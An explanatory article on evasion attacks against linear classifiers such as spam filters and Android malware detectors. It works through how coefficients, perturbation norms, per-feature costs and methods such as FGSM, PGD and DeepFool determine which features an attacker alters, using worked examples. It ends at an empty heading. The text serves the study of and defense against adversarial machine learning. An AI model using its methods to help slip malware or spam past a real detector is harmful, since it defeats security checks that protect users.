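# Coefficients of linear models as a guide to which features an adversary will change

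## What are a linear model's coefficients, and what is an evasion attack?

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by multiplying each feature (a measured property of the input) by a fixed number, adding up the results and comparing the total with a threshold. The fixed numbers are the model's coefficients, or weights. Many spam filters and malware detectors work this way, and people often explain such a model by listing its weights. Drebin, a system that detects malicious Android apps, gives a similar explanation for each app by listing the features present in the app that have the largest absolute weights (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020, *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*). An attacker who wants to get a malicious app past the detector can use the same list, since it shows which edits would lower the score. How well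 the list predicts the attacker's edits depends on what a coefficient measures and on what limits the attacker.

### Logistic regression and its gradient

Logistic regression is a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability. For an input x with features x_1, …, x_d, the score is the logit

z = w·x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_dx_d + b,

where w_j is the coefficient of feature j and b is a constant, the intercept. The probability of the positive class (spam, say, or malware) is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of zero gives a probability of one half, and the inputs with a logit of zero form the decision boundary.

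The logit equals the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Raising feature j by one unit, with the other features held fixed, therefore adds w_j to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^(w_j).

A model with three features will serve as a running example. Each feature is standardised to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The weights are (2, −1, 0.5), there is no intercept, and the input is (1, 0.5, 0.5).

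| Feature | Value x_j | Weight w_j | Contribution w_j x_j | Odds after raising the feature by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | multiplied by 7.39 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | multiplied by 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | multiplied by 1.65 |

The contributions add up to a logit of 1.75, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.85. Each contribution depends on the input as well as on the weight. Features 2 and 3 have the same value here, but with the same weights, another input with a large enough value of feature 3 would give that feature the largest contribution of the three.

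A given change in a feature always shifts the logit by the same amount, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting logit. Raising feature 1 by one standard deviation takes this input's probability from 0.85 to 0.98, while the same change would take an input with a logit of −1 from 0.27 to 0.73. It is therefore easier to reason about attacks on the logit scale and convert to probabilities at the end.

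The input gradient is the list of rates at which the score changes as each feature changes, with the others held fixed. For the logit, it is the weight vector w at every input. The gradient of the probability is p(1 − p)w, which is about (0.25, −0.13, 0.06) in the running example. The gradient of the log loss, the usual penalty in training, is −(1 − p)w when the true class is positive, or about (−0.30, 0.15, −0.07). An attacker could follow any of these three gradients. They differ in length, and the loss gradient has the opposite sign because the loss rises as the score falls, but in each one the sizes of the components are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. The ranking of features by sensitivity is therefore the same for all three.

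This gradient is used both to explain a model and to attack it. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), a paper on explaining image classifiers, starts from a linear score, where the magnitude of a weight defines the importance of its pixel. It extends the idea to deep networks by taking the derivative of the score, and interprets pixels with large derivatives as those that need to change least to affect the score most. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) conclude that the gradient, whose large entries people read as an explanation, is also the most effective direction for changing the prediction locally. In a deep network this holds only near the original input, because the gradient differs from one input to the next. The logit of a logistic regression has the same gradient at every input, so the gradient gives the exact change in the logit however far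 the input moves.

### Evasion attacks and their budgets

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained model, without changing the model, so that the model misclassifies it. Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that the change is often minimal, so a person would still put an altered image in its original class.

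The vector of changes is the perturbation, written δ, so the model receives x + δ in place of x. Subtracting the old logit from the new one leaves

w·δ = w_1δ_1 + w_2δ_2 + … + w_dδ_d.

Changing a feature moves the logit by the size of the change times the feature's weight, regardless of any changes to other features. In the running example, the attacker must find a δ with w·δ below −1.75 to move the input across the boundary.

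With no limit on δ this is trivial, so every account of evasion includes a budget, a cap on the size of the perturbation. Take δ = (−0.6, 0.6, −0.3), which lowers the logit by 1.95 to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45. Three common ways of measuring its size give three answers:

- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes: 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.5.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.36 + 0.36 + 0.09) = 0.9.
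- The L∞ norm is the largest single change: 0.6.

An attacker could also lower feature 1 by 0.9 and leave the rest alone. This brings the logit to −0.05, so it also evades the classifier, and the change has size 0.9 under all three norms. The two attacks are equally large under L2, but the single-feature edit is much smaller under L1 and larger under L∞. The best attack takes a different form under each norm, so predicting which features an attacker will change requires knowing the norm as well as the coefficients.

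The right norm depends on what limits the attacker in practice. Drebin describes an app by more than a million yes-or-no features, each coded 1 or 0, so the L1 norm counts how many features the attacker has switched. Melis and colleagues use it because an attacker who has to keep malicious code working can reasonably alter only a few features. A budget can also give some changes more weight than others.

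The attacker is usually assumed to seek either the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary or the lowest classifier score achievable within a fixed limit on the perturbation's size. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, argue for the second formulation, because a defender can defeat an input that only just crosses the boundary by adjusting the threshold slightly.

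All this assumes a white-box attacker, one who knows the model's weights. An attacker who doesn't know them can collect similar data, query the target model for labels where possible, train a surrogate model, and use its coefficients in place of the unknown ones.

### The spam-filter origins of the problem

Researchers first posed the problem in this form for spam. By 2004 spammers had learnt to fool filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled the contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Their classifier was naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, so its log-odds are a sum with one term per feature. Changing a feature lowers the sum by a known amount and carries a known penalty for the adversary. The adversary looks for the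 set of changes with the smallest total penalty that takes the message below the threshold, and makes them only if evasion is worth more than that penalty. A spammer, for instance, will not edit an email so heavily that it no longer sells the product.

That model gives the adversary complete knowledge of the classifier. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this assumption unrealistic and asked what an attacker could do by submitting messages and seeing which were blocked. They proved that when the features are continuous, an attacker who starts with one blocked message and one accepted message can estimate a linear classifier's weights, up to a common scale, as closely as desired. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of features. The problem is harder with yes-or-no features, because even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the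 classification is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. If all changes count equally, an attacker can still find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Keeping the coefficients secret therefore gives a linear filter limited protection against an attacker who can query it freely.

Earlier evasion methods covered only linear classifiers and a related family. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues replaced them with gradient descent, in which the attacker repeatedly steps against the gradient of the classifier's score and returns to the edge of the budget whenever a step overshoots it. The method works for any classifier with a differentiable score, and the team used it to evade detectors of malicious PDF files, including support vector machines and neural networks. For a linear classifier the gradient is just w, so the older problem is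 the method's simplest case. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to work on spam filters in 2004. They call it a misconception that the field began in 2014, the date many later papers give, when work on deep networks and images drew wide attention.

The spam models penalized each change separately, but in many applications an attacker has less freedom. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) lists constraints on an attacker, including that they cannot modify correlated features independently.

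### Correlation, and two meanings of "importance"

The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the features tend to rise and fall together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. If the features are standardised, their covariance equals their correlation. The covariance matrix, Σ, contains the covariance of every pair of features, with the variances on its diagonal. A non-zero entry off the diagonal means that those two features are correlated.

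Σ describes the population of inputs and does not appear in w·x + b, so two senses of "feature importance" can give different results. Suppose that in the running example features 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.8 and feature 2 is uncorrelated with both. Raising feature 3 by one standard deviation, with the other features held fixed, raises the logit by 0.5. If we instead draw a new input and learn only that its feature 3 is one standard deviation above average, our best linear guess is that its feature 1 is 0.8 above average, so we should expect its logit to be higher by 0.5 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.1. The first number measures how much the logit responds to feature 3 alone, while the second also depends on the correlation between features 3 and 1 in the data. If the model is any good, the second number also reflects how much feature 3 reveals about the outcome.

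Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, study this split using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a total among contributors. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected score when that feature becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the features could become known. The observational version updates the expectations for the unknown features each time a feature becomes known, so correlated features share credit. The interventional version leaves those expectations unchanged, and a linear model then gives feature j the credit w_j(x_j − μ_j), where μ_j is the feature's mean. In the running example, where the means are zero, the interventional credits are the contributions in the table. One of the paper's simulated models has weights 1, 2 and 3 and an input of (1, 1, 1). With independent features, both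 versions give credits of 1, 2 and 3. With a correlation of 0.8 between the last two features, the observational credits work out at 1, 2.4 and 2.6, although the model has not changed.

The observational version can even credit a feature that the model ignores. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using US health-survey data on 25,535 people. The model did not use body mass index, but when they included it among the features to be explained, it received credit because it correlates with features that the model does use. This helps an auditor who suspects that a model relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute. But an attacker who changed only the body mass index would not change the score.

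Which version to prefer depends on the purpose. In one example where the data matter more, the team took real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model whose training drives many coefficients to zero. Ranking the genes by observational credit recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional credit. A lasso tends to keep only a few features from a correlated group, so a biologist who looked only at the non-zero coefficients would miss dropped genes that may still be worth testing in the laboratory.

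*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024), which compares the two approaches, points out a drawback of the interventional version. Changing only one of two correlated features can produce combinations far from anything in the training data, some of them physically impossible. An attacker can't submit an impossible input, but if the attacker can make the edit, a linear model will score the unusual combination by the same formula as any other.

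The loan experiment in Chen and colleagues' paper comes closest to an evasion attack. The team trained a logistic regression to predict default by borrowers on LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by one of two versions of the Shapley value, set up to ten of them to their averages in that order, and tracked the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much further under the interventional ranking. The arithmetic nearly guarantees this, because moving a feature to its mean in a linear model changes the log-odds by exactly the size of that feature's interventional Shapley value. The experiment also fixed the size of each change in advance, whereas a real attacker would choose it. But its measure is the right one for evasion, because an applicant's success depends on the model's score, however the features relate to actual default.

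## Which features does a gradient attack on a linear model move, and by how much?

An attacker who can choose the size of every change has to divide a limited budget among the features. For a linear model, the best division can be calculated exactly, and its proportions depend only on the weights and the norm. The input's logit affects only how large the total change must be.

### One direction for each class

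Let y be 1 for an input whose true class is positive and 0 for an input whose true class is negative. The log loss is

L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

Since the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p)w, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss as [−y(1 − p) + (1 − y)p]w, which simplifies to

∇L = (p − y)w.

Since p lies strictly between 0 and 1, p − y is negative for every positive input and positive for every negative one. An attacker who wants to raise the loss pushes positive inputs against w and negative inputs along it. In *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, Haldar and Song (2023) derive the best attack on logistic regression under an L∞ budget and find that it depends on the input only through its class. Liu and colleagues call a single perturbation that works on most inputs a "universal attack", and note that finding one may require a number of training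 samples. Against a logistic regression, an attacker who knows the weights can read the perturbation's direction from them and only has to choose its length.

The gradient's length is a poor guide to how much an attack moves the features. A positive input with a logit of 10 has p − y of about −0.000045, so its loss gradient is about 11,000 times shorter than that of a positive input on the boundary, though both point the same way. Steps proportional to the raw gradient would barely move a confidently classified input. The usual attacks avoid this by rescaling the gradient to a set length or keeping only its signs.

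### The smallest change that reaches the boundary

If an input has a positive logit z, the attacker needs a perturbation δ with w·δ = −z to bring it to the boundary. Many perturbations satisfy that equation, and which of them is smallest depends on the norm.

The L1 norm counts a unit of change equally for every feature, and changing feature j by one unit moves the logit by |w_j|. The attacker therefore does best to change only the feature with the largest absolute weight. In the running example, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a logit of 1.75, that is feature 1, and lowering it by 1.75/2 = 0.875 brings the logit to zero.

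The L∞ norm measures only the largest change to any feature, so the attacker moves every feature with a nonzero weight by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the logit. In the running example, moving all three features by one unit lowers the logit by 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, so a step of 0.5 is enough.

The L2 norm falls in between. The squared length of δ is a sum of squared changes, so each further bit of change to a feature costs more than the last. The marginal cost of moving feature j is proportional to |δ_j|, while the gain is always |w_j|, and the attacker does best when the ratio of gain to cost is the same for every feature. This makes δ proportional to w. Geometrically, the input travels to the boundary by the shortest straight line, which meets it at a right angle. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the result as

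δ = −(z/‖w‖₂²)w.

The squared length of the weight vector in the running example is 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.25, so δ is −w/3.

| Norm | Smallest perturbation | Its size in that norm | Fall in the logit due to features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.667, 0.333, −0.167) | 0.764 | 1.33, 0.33, 0.08 |
| L1 | (−0.875, 0, 0) | 0.875 | 1.75, 0, 0 |
| L∞ | (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |

Feature 3 has a quarter of feature 1's weight. It moves a quarter as far under L2, not at all under L1, and just as far under L∞. Someone who knows the coefficients but not the norm can at least predict that a feature never moves further than one with a larger absolute weight.

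An attacker who wants the lowest possible score within a fixed budget moves the same features, in the same direction and ratio, as one who wants the shortest route to the boundary, but uses the whole budget. With a budget of 1, the logit in the running example falls to −0.54 under L2, −0.25 under L1 and −1.75 under L∞. The L∞ attack looks strongest partly because its budget allows the largest perturbations, since an L∞ budget of 1 permits a Euclidean length of up to 1.73.

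### The dual norm

One formula covers all three cases. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, define the dual norm of a vector u as

‖u‖_* = the largest value of u·v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The dual norm of the weight vector, ‖w‖_*, is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can shift the logit. A perturbation of size ε can shift it by at most ε‖w‖_*, so the smallest perturbation that brings a logit z to zero has size |z|/‖w‖_*.

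The L2 norm is its own dual, while L1 and L∞ are each other's duals. An L1 attacker's power therefore depends on the largest absolute weight, and an L∞ attacker's power depends on the sum of the absolute weights. In the running example, the dual norms of w are 2.29 for an L2 budget, 2 for an L1 budget and 3.5 for an L∞ budget. Dividing 1.75 by each gives the sizes in the table.

DeepFool's general version covers every Lp norm with p above 1. The Lp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power p. Feature j moves in proportion to |w_j| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). In the running example, feature 1 moves 16 times as far as feature 3 when p is 1.5, four times as far when p is 2 and twice as far when p is 3. The ratio approaches 1, its value in the L∞ attack, as p grows, and increases without limit as p approaches 1, where in the limit only the feature with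 the largest weight moves.

The forecast is ambiguous when the largest weights tie or a weight is exactly zero. If several features tie for the largest absolute weight, an L1 attacker can change any one of them or split the same total change among them, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out. Near-ties also make the forecast less reliable. With weights of 2 and −1.9, the formula selects the first feature, but using the second would require a change only about 5 per cent larger, so a small error in the estimated weights or a slight difference in how easy the features are to change could reverse the choice. For a feature with zero weight, *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) adopts the convention that the sign of zero is zero, which leaves the feature unchanged. An L∞ attacker could move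 it without increasing the size of the perturbation, but this would not affect the model's output.

Measuring a perturbation by the number of features it changes gives another forecast. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) lists this count, known as L0, among the common measures. If a change can be of any size, changing any one feature with a nonzero weight is enough, so L0 alone does not predict which feature the attacker will choose. If each change is also capped, the attacker should take the features in order of absolute weight and move each by up to the cap until the input crosses the boundary. A list of the top coefficients gives this order exactly. In the running example, with a cap of 0.8, changing feature 1 lowers the logit by 1.6, and the attacker needs feature 2 for the remaining 0.15.

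### Crossing the boundary with uncertain weights

These smallest perturbations stop on the boundary, so a real attack has to go slightly further. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen theirs by 2 per cent. An attacker who works from a surrogate model has to go further still, because the target's boundary lies somewhere else. Gubri (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbation Intensity Achieving Chosen Intra-Technique Transferability Level for Logistic Regression*, computes the L2 attack on the surrogate and multiplies it by a factor that gives the attacker a chosen probability of fooling the target. The factor is calculated from the statistical uncertainty in the fitted coefficients.

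That uncertainty can be large even when accuracy is stable. Gubri used two routines to fit a logistic regression without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) to a public spam dataset. The two models classified 92.61 and 92.75 per cent of new messages correctly, but the 41st coefficient was −48.08 in one and −3.07 in the other. Relative to a feature with the same coefficient in both, an L2 forecast based on the first model would predict that the attacker moves the 41st feature nearly 16 times as far as a forecast based on the second would. A surrogate can therefore match the target's accuracy and still give a poor forecast of which features an attacker with full knowledge would change.

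### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the L∞ attack with a fixed budget. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as a cheap way to attack neural networks. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each component, and multiplies by ε:

δ = ε sign(∇L).

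For a logistic regression, the fast gradient sign perturbation is −ε sign(w) when the true class is positive and ε sign(w) when it is negative. Because the method uses only the sign of the gradient, (p − y)w, the sizes of the weights and of p − y don't affect the perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the method is exact for this model, meaning that no other perturbation within the same L∞ budget increases the loss more.

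The attack moves every feature with a nonzero weight by ε, regardless of the size of the weight, and the sign of the weight predicts the direction. Moving feature j shifts the logit by ε|w_j|. The size of a coefficient therefore predicts the feature's share of the total shift, which is |w_j| divided by the sum of all the absolute weights. In the running example the shares are 57, 29 and 14 per cent.

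Comparing a logistic regression's absolute weights with the sizes of the changes made by FGSM can mislead an analyst who is checking an explanation. FGSM changes every feature by the same amount, so the comparison finds no relationship, even though the attacker used only the coefficients. Multiplying each change by its weight before ranking restores the agreement. With an L2 attack either comparison works, but the effect on the logit is more concentrated, because each feature's share is proportional to its squared weight. In the running example, the L2 shares are 76, 19 and 5 per cent.

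FGSM discards the magnitudes of the weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues show the effect in an image. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images. The model misclassified 1.6 per cent of the original images, and 99 per cent after FGSM with ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. They also displayed the weights as one image and their signs as another. The second image is the optimal perturbation, but they remark that a person would not readily recognise it as related to the difference between a 3 and a 7. A pixel with a weight close to zero is as prominent in it as the most influential pixel. Such weights are also the most likely to change sign when someone refits the model on new data. An attacker with a surrogate may therefore move many features the wrong way, but this does little to weaken the attack because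 those features have little effect on the score.

### Why repeating the step adds nothing

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is FGSM repeated in smaller steps. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who takes a step of size α along the signs of the gradient, pulls back any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Recomputing the gradient is useful if its signs change between steps. On a logistic regression they never do, so each feature keeps moving in the same direction until it has moved by ε. The result is the FGSM solution, and further steps don't change it.

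Repetition can still help under L2 when the features have limits of their own, such as a pixel that cannot be darker than black. Under L∞, the attacker can run FGSM once and cut each feature back to its permitted range without affecting the others. Under L2, if one feature is cut back, the others must change more to make up for it. If feature 1 in the running example could fall by no more than 0.5, the smallest L2 perturbation would change from (−0.667, 0.333, −0.167) to (−0.5, 0.6, −0.3). The changes to features 2 and 3 nearly double, although their weights stay the same. Repeated steps that respect both the budget and the limits will find this kind of redistribution.

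### Many small changes

Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear case to explain how changes too small to notice can defeat a classifier. If a model has n weights with an average absolute size of m, an L∞ attack that changes each feature by at most ε shifts the logit by εmn. The total shift can therefore grow in proportion to the number of features, while the largest single change stays at ε. As a result, a classifier can be affected by changes it might reasonably be expected to ignore, such as those smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, which an ordinary digital image with 8 bits per pixel discards.

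If a linear model has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, an attacker who moves each feature by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the logit reduces it by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5. An input with a logit of 2.5 goes to −2.5, and its predicted probability of belonging to the positive class drops from 0.92 to 0.08.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each feature goes up or down by 0.1, each one adds or subtracts 0.005, and the expected total is zero. The standard deviation of the total is 0.005 × √1,000, or about 0.16, so the deliberate attack is about 32 standard deviations from the mean of the random changes. A typical set of random changes leaves the input's probability between about 0.91 and 0.93. A test with random noise would make this model look very stable.

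The shift grows in proportion to n only if the average size of the weights does not change as features are added. With 1,000 independent standardised features, weights of 0.05 give the logit a standard deviation of about 1.6 across the population. A model with 4,000 such features and the same spread of logits would have weights of 0.025, and the attack would shift its logit by 10, twice the original shift. Constant weights would have made the shift four times as large. When the spread of logits is fixed, the shift grows with the square root of n, which still favours the attacker. Lecture notes from MIT make the same argument for linear regression, with the qualification that a high-dimensional weight vector "usually" has a large L1 norm.

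Models like this are the hardest to summarise with a short list of coefficients. If 1,000 weights are equal in size, each feature accounts for 0.1 per cent of the damage, and the top ten features account for 1 per cent. An L1 attacker would normally concentrate on one feature, but here all 1,000 are equally good targets. Moving one feature by 100 units has the same L1 norm, and the same effect, as moving all of them by 0.1.

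Li and colleagues attacked a logistic regression under a small L∞ budget. They trained the model on 12,665 MNIST images of handwritten zeros and ones, with one weight for each of the 784 pixels, and tested it on another 2,115. They ran PGD for 40 steps of size 1, allowing each pixel to change by at most 8 on a scale of 256, or about 3 per cent of the range. The attack raised the number of errors from 1 to 572, reducing accuracy from 99.95 to 72.96 per cent. The altered images still closely resemble the originals.

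With these settings, every pixel that the attack moves reaches its limit at the eighth step. The other 32 steps change nothing, and a single FGSM step of 8 would have produced the same images. The attack shifts every image's logit towards the wrong class by the same amount, ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The model still classified 73 per cent of the images correctly because their logits started further than that from the boundary. A defender who knows the weights and the logits of the test images can therefore calculate the accuracy under this attack for any budget without running it.

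### Several classes

With more than two classes, a linear classifier computes a score for each class from that class's weight vector and chooses the class with the highest score. To move an input from class A to class B, the attacker has to close the gap between the two scores, and the gradient of that gap is w_A − w_B. If a feature has large weights of the same sign in both classes, changing it moves both scores in the same direction and may have little effect on the gap. In softmax regression, the extension of logistic regression to several classes, the weights of a single class are not well defined, because adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

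An attacker who will accept any wrong class finds the smallest change to the input that reaches each one, then uses the smallest of these changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculate the size of each change by dividing the gap in score between the current class and the wrong class by the dual norm of the difference in their weights. Suppose three classes have the following weights and no intercepts, and the input is (0.4, 0.6, 0).

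| Class | Weights | Score | Size of the smallest change from A under L1, L2 and L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1, −1) | 1.8 | – |
| B | (3, −1, 1) | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.42, 0.3 |
| C | (0, 1, −1) | 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |

The model assigns the input to class A, whose largest weight is on feature 1. The norm determines both which features the attacker changes and which class this input ends up in. Under L1 or L2, the smallest change that alters the prediction lowers only feature 1, by 0.4, and moves the input to class C. Under L∞, it lowers feature 2 and raises feature 3, both by 0.3, and moves the input to class B. Feature 1 has a weight of 3 in both A and B, so changing it would not narrow the gap between their scores.

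For an input whose true class is A, the loss gradient is the sum of the differences w_k − w_A over the rival classes k, each multiplied by the probability of that class. Those probabilities vary from input to input, so the inputs of a class no longer share a single gradient direction, even though all the scores are linear, and FGSM is no longer exact. In the example, classes B and C are equally probable, so the gradient gives equal weight to w_B − w_A and w_C − w_A. FGSM therefore lowers feature 1 as well, which does not help B overtake A. Even so, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with ε = 0.25 to raise a softmax classifier's error rate on MNIST digits to 99.9 per cent.

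### Nonlinear models

In a nonlinear model, the gradient at the original input takes the place of the weights, and the formulas above become approximations. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) estimates the required perturbation size by dividing the gap the attacker must close by the dual norm of the gradient. This estimate is exact for a linear model, but for a neural network it is reliable only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the input and the boundary.

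DeepFool handles a changing gradient by treating the model as linear at the current point, moving the input to the boundary of that linear model, and repeating with a new gradient until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure need not find the smallest perturbation, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) confirms that it sometimes does not. The smallest L2 perturbation must meet the decision boundary at a right angle, but DeepFool's perturbations often do not. On a linear model the first step does, so the problem does not arise.

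Comparing FGSM with PGD gives a rough idea of how much the gradient changes. Li and colleagues attacked a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 3 per cent of its range. FGSM cut the network's accuracy from 93.34 to 47.61 per cent, while PGD cut it to 0.01 per cent. The two attacks would have given the same figure on a logistic regression. The features with the largest gradients at the original input therefore predict a PGD attack's first step on a network like this, but they can be a poor guide to the changes the attack finally makes.

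On GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that FGSM's perturbations were about 25 times as long as DeepFool's. They measured Euclidean length, which DeepFool tries to minimise and FGSM does not, and they used a single value of FGSM's ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of the images. Even in the running example, where the model is linear and each attack is optimal under its own norm, the L∞ perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.87, against 0.76 for the L2 one. Some of the reported gap therefore comes from the choice of norm and the single ε, not from the network's nonlinearity.

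The closed form is exact for any linear part of a network. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) applies it to the last layer of a binary classifier, where the inputs are the network's internal features instead of pixels. Within a budget of ε, the worst change to the score is ε times the dual norm of that layer's weights. Those weights show which internal features an attacker would most like to shift, but the attacker can change them only by changing the original input, and the layers in between are not linear.

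## How do units, costs and forbidden changes alter the forecast?

The forecasts so far assume that one unit of change costs the attacker the same for every feature. This is reasonable for image pixels, which share a scale, but it makes little sense for a loan application, where one feature may be in euros and another a count of missed payments.

### Units and standardised coefficients

Suppose a logistic regression predicts loan default from income in thousands of euros, with a weight of −0.04, and the number of missed payments, with a weight of 0.5. Missed payments rank first by absolute weight. If the bank switches to recording income in hundreds of thousands of euros, an income of 50 becomes 0.5, and the weight has to become −4 to keep the contribution at −2. Income now ranks first. Multiplying a feature's values by k divides its weight by k. The contribution, the logit and every prediction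 stay the same, but the choice of unit can make the weight any size.

Without regularisation, refitting the model in the new unit gives the same predictions. With a penalty on large weights, the two fits differ, because a feature measured in a larger unit has a larger weight and is therefore penalised more.

An L1 attack calculated from the first version changes missed payments, and one calculated from the second changes income. Both are correct, but for different attackers. For the first attacker, changing income by a thousand euros is as hard as changing the number of missed payments by one, while for the second, it takes a change of a hundred thousand euros to be as hard.

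The usual remedy is the standardised coefficient, w_jσ_j, where σ_j is the feature's standard deviation. It gives the change in the logit when the feature rises by one standard deviation. It does not depend on the unit, because a change of unit that divides w_j by k also multiplies σ_j by k. If the standard deviation is 20 thousand euros for income and 1 for missed payments, the standardised coefficients are −0.8 and 0.5, so income ranks first. The weights in the running example are already standardised.

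Standardising removes the arbitrary unit, but an L1 forecast from standardised coefficients is right only if a change of one standard deviation is equally hard for the attacker to make in every feature. The standard deviation measures how much applicants differ from one another, not how hard it is for one applicant to change. Age, for example, varies widely among applicants, but none of them can change it.

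For yes-or-no features, standardising can make the forecast worse. If a fraction q of all apps have a feature, its standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 for a feature in half of all apps and about 0.1 for one in 1 per cent of them. If the two features have equal raw weights, the common one gets a standardised coefficient about five times as large. But if an attacker can add either feature with a single edit, either edit lowers the score by the same amount, so the raw weights give the better forecast.

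Min-max scaling, another common choice, maps a feature's lowest observed value to 0 and its highest to 1. This multiplies the weight by the feature's range, so a single record can determine the ranking. If the lowest income in the loan data is zero and one applicant earns 500 thousand euros, the rescaled weight of income is −20. If missed payments range from 0 to 5, their rescaled weight is 2.5. Income then looks eight times as influential as missed payments, compared with 1.6 times under standardisation.

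### A separate cost for each feature

A more direct approach is to include the attacker's costs in the budget. A weighted L1 budget limits the sum of c_j|δ_j|, where c_j is the cost of changing feature j by one unit. Spending one unit of the budget on feature j changes it by 1/c_j and moves the logit by |w_j|/c_j, so the attacker spends the whole budget on the feature with the largest ratio. Standardised coefficients are the special case in which c_j = 1/σ_j.

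In the running example, the weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and the logit is 1.75. If the costs per unit of change are (5, 1, 1), the ratios of absolute weight to cost are 0.4, 1 and 0.5, so the attack shifts from feature 1 to feature 2. Reaching the boundary costs 1.75 through feature 2, 3.5 through feature 3 and 4.375 through feature 1, so feature 1 is now the worst choice despite having the largest weight.

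A weighted squared budget limits the sum of c_jδ_j². The marginal cost of moving feature j is now 2c_j|δ_j|. As in the ordinary L2 attack, the ratio of gain to marginal cost must be the same for every feature, so each δ_j is proportional to w_j/c_j. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is

δ_j = −z(w_j/c_j) / (w_1²/c_1 + … + w_d²/c_d).

If the budget instead limits the largest c_j|δ_j|, every feature with a nonzero weight moves by an amount proportional to 1/c_j, whatever the size of its weight.

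| What the budget limits | Attack with costs (1, 1, 1) | Attack with costs (5, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of c_j\|δ_j\| | (−0.875, 0, 0) | (0, 1.75, 0) |
| Sum of c_jδ_j² | (−0.667, 0.333, −0.167) | (−0.341, 0.854, −0.427) |
| Largest c_j\|δ_j\| | (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | (−0.184, 0.921, −0.921) |

When costs are equal, a feature never moves further than one with a larger absolute weight. Here the costs are unequal, and under the squared budget feature 3 moves further than feature 1 even though its weight is a quarter as large. Feature 1 still accounts for 39 per cent of the fall in the logit, against 12 per cent for feature 3, because its smaller change is multiplied by a larger weight.

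If the cost of changing a feature is proportional to its absolute weight, the L1 forecast ranks all features equally. With costs of (2, 1, 0.5), an attacker can reach the boundary through any one of the three features at a cost of 1.75. Under the squared budget, the attacker moves all three by 0.5. If cost rises faster than the absolute weight, the ranking reverses. With costs of (4, 1, 0.25), the squares of the weights, reaching the boundary costs 3.5 through feature 1 but only 0.875 through feature 3.

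In security, the features with large weights may also be costly for an adversary to change. For example, a malware detector may put large weights on behaviours that the malware needs to do its work, such as sending text messages. The coefficients contain no information about these costs, so a forecaster has to get them from knowledge of the application.

### Features the attacker cannot change

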